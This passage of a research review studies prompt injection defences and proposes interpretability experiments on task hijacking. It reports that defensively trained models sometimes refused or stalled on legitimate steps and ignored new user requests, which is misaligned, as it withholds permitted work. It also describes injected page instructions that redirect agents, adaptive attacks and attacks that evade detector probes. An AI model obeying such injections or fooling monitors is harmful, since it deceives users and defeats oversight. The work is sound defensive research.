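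Training changes only these numbers, of which Llama 3.3 70B has 46,080. Each training example contains a user's instruction and a conflicting instruction in untrusted text, and the model is trained to favour the answer that follows the user. Because every head has its own gates, a head that helps the model follow instructions can largely ignore a web page while another continues to retrieve facts from it.

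This is gating in the statistical sense, since a sentence's effect depends on its label. But the label records where the text came from, not what the user asked for. The task units in the Stroop network change with the task, whereas these gates are the same whether the user wants a summary or a translation. The method can therefore protect the user's task without representing it. Its success is evidence that controlling the flow of information can prevent hijacking, but not that an ordinary model's task representation controls that flow.

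In AgentDojo, the set of simulated agent tasks, the gates cut the share of attacks that succeeded against Llama 3.3 from 23.1% to 0.9%, and the agent completed slightly more of its ordinary tasks. In AgentDyn, where outside content can also contain instructions that the agent legitimately needs, the share of successful attacks fell from 18.5% to 1.4%, but the share of tasks completed with no attack present also dropped, from 33.7% to 18.3%.

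The gates can also make attacks harder to notice. When Shilov and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b to summarise emails and report any injected instructions, it flagged 11% of injections with the gates off and 3% with all the gates on. It obeyed fewer than 1% of the injections in both cases. A system that needs both protection and warnings may therefore need a separate detector.

### Training models to separate instructions from data

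Other defences change the model itself. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed the instruction hierarchy, which ranks sources of text by privilege and trains the model to follow higher-ranking instructions when they conflict with lower-ranking ones. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts by users to override higher-ranking instructions.

SecAlign trains a model on pairs of answers to prompts that contain an injection. One answer follows the user and the other follows the injected instruction, and training makes the model prefer the first. Shilov and colleagues trained their gates on the same data, so comparing the two shows the effect of the training method.

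ASIDE marks untrusted text by rotating each untrusted token's vector by 90 degrees before the first layer. In two dimensions, for example, (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The word "send" therefore has one vector when the user writes it and an orthogonal one when it comes from a web page. Some brain areas similarly use separate subspaces for different tasks, but in ASIDE engineers impose the separation and the model has to learn to use it. In Shilov and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-20b lost most of its ability to call tools after ASIDE training, completing 10% of tasks in AgentDojo and almost none in three other sets.

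As a side effect, SecAlign often made Llama 3.3 answer a worked example in the prompt instead of the final question. On a set of maths word problems where the prompt began with one worked example, the model's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 2.0% with SecAlign. With the gates, it was 93.2%.

A similar problem appeared in conversations with three unrelated instructions, one of which came with outside data. The original model and the gated one carried out nearly all the instructions. When the data came with the second instruction, the SecAlign model completed that instruction only 43% of the time. One conversation began with a question about Thai food. The SecAlign model then ignored data about chocolate chip cookies and wrote a recipe for pad thai. When asked next why it is a bad idea to give a mouse a cookie, it wrote "Now, let's get back to cooking" and continued the recipe.

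The SecAlign model resisted changes to the first task from the user as well as from attackers. Some patients with prefrontal damage similarly persist with an old rule. Shilov and colleagues suspect that SecAlign's training data, which contained only single exchanges, taught the model a shortcut. They expect more varied data to reduce the problem.

### Instructions that the agent should follow

An agent cannot ignore every instruction in a tool's output, because the user's task may depend on following some of them. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked an agent to change a password, and the website instructed it to enter a code from the user's inbox. The original model retrieved the code and completed the change. After defensive training, the model stopped and asked the user for the code, although the user had told it to finish the job without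 further help.

Dhouib and colleagues attribute such failures to imbalanced training. The model gets many examples in which following a tool's output is wrong and few in which it is right, so it can learn to use the output only as information and never follow it.

Their own method starts from the idea that an attacked model should behave as it would have done without the attack. The model first generates practice tasks, many of which require it to act on legitimate guidance from a tool, and solves them. It also writes injections for the tools' outputs. A copy of the model then trains on both the clean and the injected versions, always with the original model's predictions on the clean version as the target:

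loss = sum over tokens of KL(original on clean text ‖ copy on clean or injected text)

KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero when they match. The copy is rewarded only for continuing as if the injection were absent, not for refusing in itself. The table gives results for Gemma 4 12B.

| Test and defence | Task completed, no attack | Task completed, under attack | Attack succeeded |
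|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, none | 84.5% | 64.0% | 39.5% |
| AgentDojo, SecAlign | 77.3% | 74.8% | 1.1% |
| AgentDojo, RAISED | 83.5% | 80.5% | 1.0% |
| AgentDyn, none | 61.7% | 55.5% | 53.4% |
| AgentDyn, SecAlign | 45.6% | 46.2% | 1.0% |
| AgentDyn, RAISED | 60.0% | 55.5% | 1.6% |

SecAlign and RAISED stopped almost all the attacks, but RAISED preserved more of the agent's ordinary work. The middle column matters most for protecting the task, because an agent can resist every attack by doing nothing. For example, PromptGuard 2, a commercial-style filter, reduced successful attacks in AgentDojo from 39.5% to 16.1%, but tasks completed under attack also fell, from 64.0% to 42.9%. Repeating the user's task after the untrusted text, which had helped in Qin and colleagues' tests, lowered attack success only to 34.1%.

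A defence's effect on task performance also depends on the model. SecAlign made Gemma worse at AgentDyn, but in Shilov and colleagues' tests it improved Llama 3.3, which completed 41.7% of the tasks when there was no attack, up from 33.7%.

### Attackers who adapt

The attacks in the table did not adapt to the defence, but a determined attacker would try again. Shilov and colleagues tested adaptive attacks with RL-Hammer, which trains a small language model to rewrite an injected command until the target obeys it. The attacker has access only to the target's responses. Gpt-oss-20b obeyed none of the original commands in one standard set, but up to 97% of the rewritten ones. The next table gives the highest success rate among the trained attackers.

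| Model | No defence | SecAlign | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, whose weights are secret, followed 36% of commands from an attacker trained against it. The gated models followed a smaller share, but this may be partly because RL-Hammer needs some early successes to learn from and had hardly any against the gates. An attacker with full access to the gated gpt-oss-20b could still reach a 50% success rate by using roughly three times as much computation as the undefended model required.

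Detectors that read a model's internal signals give attackers who can access those signals another target. When Qin and colleagues optimised attacks to fool the BASIS probe for obedience, 24% of them both succeeded and escaped rejection, compared with 0.6% of ordinary attacks. The test used only 50 attacks on one model. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) found the same pattern for jailbreaks. A detector with a reported attack success rate of 0% let through 46% on average once the attacks targeted its signals. Even when a model's internal signals contain information about an attack, a probe may not detect it reliably, because the attacker may be able to change what the probe reads and still get the model to obey.

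### Limiting what the agent can do

All these defences try to keep the model on the right task or detect when it has strayed. Another approach is to assume that an attack may succeed and limit what the agent can do. Dhouib and colleagues describe one such system, CaMeL, which derives the sequence of steps from the user's request alone and enforces rules from outside the model about which actions are permitted. Pinjari and Saint-Germain describe a related design that fixes the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted content.

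Such a system could block an attack without determining whether the injection had replaced the task, confused the model about who was speaking or shifted its attention. In the attack on Comet, the user had asked only for a summary of a Reddit page. A plan made from that request would not have included opening Gmail or posting a comment, so the software could have blocked both, even if the attacker's task had completely replaced the user's in the model. A rule in the prompt offers weaker protection because it is only more text, which the model may not follow.

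Under this restriction, the agent can't change its plan when a document contains a legitimate instruction that nobody foresaw. An operator can make the agent more useful by allowing more actions, but an attacker could use those actions too.

Limiting the agent's actions also does not protect answers that require no forbidden action. The hidden text on Saxton's council page contained an instruction to tell the user that a £52 service was free. The user requested a summary, so such a limit would not stop the model from writing one with the false price.

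## Experiments that could test the hypothesis

Five experiments could test the early-formation, control and replacement claims more directly than measuring how well defences perform. They require open-weight models, because the researcher has to read and change activations.

### Why one kind of evidence is not enough

Researchers often assign a role to part of a model after finding that removing it hurts performance, that a probe can read relevant information from it, and that restoring its normal activation repairs the damage. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested whether such a part can also carry its supposed computation into another prompt. The study examined attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using simple problems about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times.

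In Qwen2.5 7B, five attention heads seemed to control arithmetic with clock times. Switching them off divided the probability of the right answer by about 6.5 on average, compared with at most 1.6 for other kinds of problem. A probe could identify the kind of problem from the heads' outputs. Restoring the most important head's activation at the prompt's tokens reversed 82% of the effect of switching the heads off.

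Quirke then copied that head's activation from a prompt about adding times into one about subtracting them. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21, but a control patch between prompts that required the same operation produced a rise of 1.34. So the head had carried over something general about the prompt rather than the operation.

No head that went through the full test produced a clean transfer, though the test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type. The method can detect some transfers, since a function vector raised success on a comparison task from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open. The same vector never worked when the prompt explicitly required the opposite task. A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence about hijacking, because a hijacked prompt still contains the user's explicit request. A task representation could also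 lie in MLPs or in larger groups of heads.

Each experiment below therefore needs to test separately whether removing the signal harms task performance (necessity), whether a probe can read the signal (decodability), and whether the signal sets the task in another prompt (transfer).

### Controls

Researchers should compare each patch with random vectors of equal size to rule out general disruption as the cause of any effect. When Wen and colleagues changed activations within eight dimensions chosen from the model's own activity, 86% of obedient runs became resistant. Changing activations within eight random dimensions still made 38% resistant. A real activation from the wrong task is a stricter control than a random vector because it resembles what the model normally produces.

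To rule out differences in wording, they can repeat Wen and colleagues' test on prompts that the model sometimes obeys and sometimes resists.

Testing a repair on harmless text that resembles the attacks shows whether the repair is selective. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) took successful jailbreaks and generated two sets of harmless prompts for each, one with the same structure and one with the same alarming words. One steering method lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on a general knowledge test by only 0.07 points, but the share of these harmless prompts that the model answered without refusing fell from 97.1% to 70.8%. For injections, the harmless texts should include pages that quote a command and pages with instructions that the user wants the agent to follow.

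Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, matched text even more closely. They presented the same command, such as "Calculate 24 plus 76", either as a request to carry out or as a note to summarise, with and without quotation marks. They trained a probe on prompts where quotation marks went with one role and tested it on prompts where they went with the other. The probe scored 0.92 in Qwen2.5 7B (chance is 0.5), while a classifier given only features such as length and punctuation scored 0.51.

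Finally, researchers should choose layers, heads and strengths on some tasks and report results on others. In Shan's test, five combinations passed the first round, but only one also passed the second.

### Crossing two tasks with two inputs

This experiment tests for gating. Each prompt pairs one of two tasks, such as naming a country's capital or its currency, with one of two countries, such as Japan or Peru. Each combination must have a different answer, so that the output shows which task and country the model used.

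Variengien and Winsor (2023) followed this rule in *Look Before You Leap*, a study of how language models answer questions about short texts. They copied the last token's activation from a donor prompt into a recipient prompt with a different question and a different story. In Pythia 2.8B, copying it before layer 13 changed nothing, and copying it after layer 27 made the model give the donor's answer. Copying it around layers 15 and 16 made the model answer the donor's question about the recipient's story. Transferring the question this way worked well in 98 of 106 combinations of model and task.

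To patch only the task state, the researcher should take it from a prompt about a third country, such as Kenya, so that it cannot carry "Tokyo" or "Lima". The patch must also come after the task has reached the last token but before the country has. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found such a point in a Llama model that counted forward through the days of the week. In 81% of cases, a patch at layer 15 changed the number of days to add without changing the starting day.

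The measure is a difference in log-probability:

M = log P(Tokyo) − log P(Lima)

The numbers below are invented values of M.

| | Japan | Peru | Effect of country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed push, currency state | +3 | −3 | 6 |
| Fixed push, capital state patched in | +3 | −3 | 6 |
| Gating, currency state | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| Gating, capital state patched in | +5 | −5 | 10 |

The interaction is 6 − 6 = 0 for the fixed push and 10 − 2 = 8 for gating. Under a fixed push, the patch raises "Tokyo" and "Lima" equally, so M stays the same. The patch can still make the model answer "Tokyo" for Japan and "Lima" for Peru, as gating would. Variengien and Winsor's crossed answers are therefore compatible with both a fixed push and gating.

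A patch might also produce an interaction by amplifying every difference between the countries. To check, the researcher can repeat the calculation with the two currencies, "yen" and "sol". General amplification would increase the country's effect on both the capitals and the currencies. If the capital state gates the input, the effect on the capitals should grow while the effect on the currencies shrinks.

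If the interaction is no larger than the one from wrong-task patches, on tasks the researcher did not use to choose the layer, that would count against the control claim. If the experiment finds gating, researchers could repeat it with two web pages in place of the two countries, one page with a command and one without, to test whether a summarising state makes the model less responsive to commands.

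### Patching the request as well as the last token

Most patching studies of attacks have patched only the last token, so this experiment patches earlier tokens too. Each pair of prompts uses the same document, preceded by "Summarise the text below." in one prompt and "Translate the text below." in the other. At every layer, the researcher swaps activations between the two runs at the request, at its full stop, throughout the document, and at the last token, then measures how much of the gap between the two behaviours each swap closes.

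Swapping the whole request in the lowest layers amounts to rewriting the prompt, so success there would not be evidence of a task representation. Swapping the full stop is more informative, because the full stop contains none of the request's words and comes before the document.

The document patch tests whether the task shapes how the model reads the document (an early task set) or whether the model processes the document in much the same way for either task and picks out what it needs at the end (late selection). The researcher copies the document's activations from the translation run into the summary run and changes nothing else. The summary should get worse if there is an early task set, but hardly change under late selection. The document's tokens may also carry a label for the task, so the researcher should repeat the patch after removing the direction that a probe can use to read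 the task.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* shows how much patching only the last token can miss. The model had to name the letter inside a given shape, such as a star, in a row of panels. The researchers designed pairs of inputs so that the output letter would show whether a patch had moved the request, the layout, the location of the answer or the answer itself. Patches to the last token up to layer 20 left the answer unchanged in at least 99.6% of cases. But replacing the outputs of 16 heads in layers 15 to 21, at the word for the shape, made the model choose the donor's panel in 85.9% of cases. The model had therefore located the right panel before that information reached the last token.

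Patching the whole residual stream, even at the right token, may not show how the relevant information got there. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) found that such a patch in Llama 3.1 8B could, from about layer 16, switch the model between relying on its context and relying on prior knowledge. The patch did not reveal that attention in layers 13 to 16 had brought in the information about which source to use. Experiments would therefore need to patch single heads afterward.

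The early-formation claim would be doubtful if exchanging the document's activations made no difference and patching the full stop, even across several layers at once, never set the task. These results would suggest that the model assembles its task only at the end of the prompt.

### Restoring the user's task during an injection

The replacement claim predicts that a hijacked model should return to the user's task if a researcher restores that task's representation. The materials are web pages with a hidden command, together with copies in which a harmless sentence of the same length replaces the command. The user requests a summary of the page. The researcher first finds directions that distinguish ordinary tasks, such as summarising and translating, without using any attacks. The patch then restores only those directions:

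h′ = h + P(h_clean − h)

Here h comes from the attacked run, h_clean comes from the run with the harmless page, and P keeps only the part along the task directions. Suppose h is (2, 5) and h_clean is (6, 1), where the first number represents the task. The patch then gives (6, 5). A control patch that restores everything except the task gives (2, 1). The patch has to go at the command's tokens or later, where the two runs differ.

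Yu and colleagues used this kind of split with a direction for the role of text. They patched activations between a request for the weather and a request for a calculation. At layer 20, swapping the part along the role direction switched the model's choice of tool in 96% of cases, while swapping the rest switched it in 6%. Both prompts were genuine requests, so swapping a direction that carried only the role should have had little effect. A direction found by comparing tasks could also carry more than the task, so the experiment needs held-out tasks.

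The researcher should score the user's task and the attacker's task separately, so that a refusal does not count as a repair. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) scores them this way. Another control is to patch in a different legitimate task, such as translation. If the patch sets the task, the model should translate the page. If the model writes a summary or merely stops obeying the attacker's command, the patch is doing something else.

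Variengien and Winsor provide an early precedent. They gave Pythia 12B a story and a question about which city it took place in, but added a sentence in Russian, repeated seven times, that named another city. Accuracy fell to 15.5%. They then patched in a middle-layer activation from one trusted prompt with the same question about a different story, and accuracy rose to 97.5%. However, the patch replaced the whole activation at the last token, so it could have worked by erasing traces of the Russian text. It also restored the answer to a single question, which is much simpler than returning an agent to its work.

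The clearest evidence against the replacement claim would be a hijacked model whose task signal already matches the one from the harmless page and that still follows the injected command after the patch. If correcting the role of the injected text then restored the summary, role confusion would be the better explanation.

### Task switching with a cue

A researcher could vary a model's preparation, as psychologists do with people, by giving it pairs such as "G7", each preceded by the cue "letter" or "digit". The researcher would put 0, 4, 16 or 64 neutral tokens between the cue and the pair, and the rest before the cue, so that the total length stays the same and only the room for preparation changes.

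The measure is the log-odds of the right answer instead of response time:

switch cost = mean log-odds on repeat trials − mean log-odds on switch trials

If these means were 3 and 2, the difference would be 1, equivalent to a fall in probability from about 95% to 88%. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) gives some reason to expect this measure to work. It reports that when models listed items such as animals, the probability of the chosen item was lower when they changed category, and the label of the new category became more active before the change.

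The two tasks have to require different answers, because otherwise a model doing the wrong task would still be right. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, models had to classify the middle letter of a string. They were almost perfect when the surrounding letters called for the same response as the middle letter, but only about 40% to 60% accurate when the surrounding letters called for the other response.

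A model's earlier answers are another source of error. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* found that answers based on the wrong rule made a weaker model more likely to use that rule again, despite its instructions. The researcher should therefore fill in the correct answer to every previous trial and compare sequences that contain the same trials in a different order.

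A probe trained on prompts with a single task can measure how active the old task still is when the new pair appears. Researchers can then test whether this activity predicts errors on individual trials, after accounting for how hard each pair is, and whether removing the activity reduces the switch cost. Blocking attention from the new pair to earlier trials would show whether the old task's influence comes from attending directly to those trials or from information already stored at the cue and the neutral tokens.

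If removing the leftover activity did not reduce the switch cost, that activity would not be causing the errors. Finding no switch cost at all would be harder to interpret, because a model could have a task set and change it perfectly.

### One repair for three kinds of attack

The broadest version of the replacement claim is that injections, jailbreaks and steering all work by changing the task. To test this, a researcher could collect examples of each in the same model, along with the same requests without the attack. The researcher would then rerun each attacked request with the task state restored from its attack-free run, using the same task directions and layer throughout. If the claim is right, the model should treat a jailbreak as the plain harmful request and refuse it, and should respond to an injection by writing the summary the user asked for.

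The task edit can be compared with two others, one that corrects the role the model assigns to a piece of text and one that strengthens refusal. If the broad claim is right, the task edit should repair the effects of injections, jailbreaks and steering. Otherwise, the role edit might work mainly on injections and the refusal edit mainly on jailbreaks. Subtracting the vector added in steering would undo the steering by definition, so the researcher should build the repair without that vector and apply it at a later layer.

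Existing results are mixed. Wen and colleagues found that injections disguised as stories or role-play looked very different from direct attacks in the early layers. Yet at layer 30, the average activation from runs that had resisted direct attacks reversed 96.5% of the disguised ones, compared with 42.1% for the average from harmless prompts. But Yu and colleagues found poor transfer between sources of injected text. A direction learned from tool outputs cut the success rate of attacks in tool outputs from 85.2% to 15.4%, but barely affected attacks in Slack messages or in an agent's stored memory. If one edit does not work across these three sources, it is unlikely to extend to jailbreaks.

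Steering may also create activations that written attacks do not. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) compared steered activations in Llama 3.2 1B with those from prompts containing increasing numbers of examples of the same behaviour. The two moved further apart as the examples increased, though an untested prompt might still produce a match. Whether a repair works on both injections and jailbreaks would therefore matter more for security than whether it also works on steering.

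The broad claim fails if each attack needs its own edit, or if the only edit that stops all three also makes the model refuse matched harmless prompts. Replacement could still explain some attacks, such as jailbreaks that hide a request in code.

### What rival accounts predict

The experiments can also distinguish three accounts of how a task controls a model. In early gating, the model forms a task representation as it reads the request, and this representation changes how it reads what follows. Late selection, described above, resembles the account Mante and colleagues proposed for monkeys. In distributed control, the task depends on many tokens, layers or steps together.

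| Experiment | Early gating | Late selection | Distributed control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tasks and two inputs | Interaction appears while the model reads the input | Interaction appears only near the answer | One patch has little effect; several together have a large one |
| Patching request and last token | Exchanging the document's activations changes the result | Exchanging them changes little; the last token switches the task | Only patches across many tokens or layers work |
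| Restoring the user's task | Works at tokens soon after the command | Works at the last token, in later layers | Needs repeated patches |
| Switching with a cue | More tokens after the cue reduce the cost | Extra tokens matter little | No single leftover signal predicts errors |
| Three kinds of attack | One early edit repairs all | One late edit repairs all | Each attack needs its own edit |

The last row applies only if the attacks do replace the task. Results showing late selection would contradict the early-formation claim but not the control claim. Distributed control would be hardest to establish, because a poorly chosen patch can also have no effect.

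### Reasoning models and agents

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* found that the model it studied worked out its progress again at each step from what it had already written. When the researchers stopped the last comma from attending to the answer before it, the model wrote that answer again in 67.8% of cases. A model cannot keep passing one internal state from token to token over a long output, because information computed at one layer can reach a later token only at a higher layer. In a model with 36 layers, the state would soon reach the last layer and could not be passed on.

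A patch at one token may therefore work briefly, then lose its effect as the model rereads the attack. Yu and colleagues saw signs of this in Qwen2.5 7B agents. Without an edit, 84.4% of the attacks in their test set succeeded. With an edit to one token at layer 24, attacks succeeded in 25.0% of one-step runs but 84.1% of runs with three or more steps. Across all runs, 54.2% of attacks succeeded with the single-token edit, compared with 32.3% when the whole tool output was edited at that layer.

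Yu and colleagues found a single-token edit that worked, which conflicts with Wen and colleagues' null result in agents. The studies used different models, and Wen and colleagues patched in an average activation, while Yu and colleagues reduced the activation along a direction that distinguished hijacked runs from resistant ones.

Researchers testing agents should repeat each patch after every tool output and at the start of every subtask. Li and colleagues similarly recommend reinstating a task between subtasks. Researchers should test a reasoning model's written reasoning separately, because it can bring back the attacker's task after a patch. They could replace a sentence of the reasoning while leaving activations elsewhere unchanged, then patch activations while keeping the text fixed.

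The control that uses one prompt with both outcomes also has to change. Researchers can save a run before each step and sample many continuations from that point. If the attack succeeds in 50% of continuations sampled from before a step and 95% of those sampled from after it, that step is a good place to patch.

Repeated patches could hold an agent to its original task so firmly that it also ignores new requests from the user. In some test runs, the user should therefore change the request halfway through, and the patched agent should follow the change. Other runs should restate the user's request in plain text after each tool output. If that works as well as restoring the internal state, the patch may only be serving as a reminder of the request.
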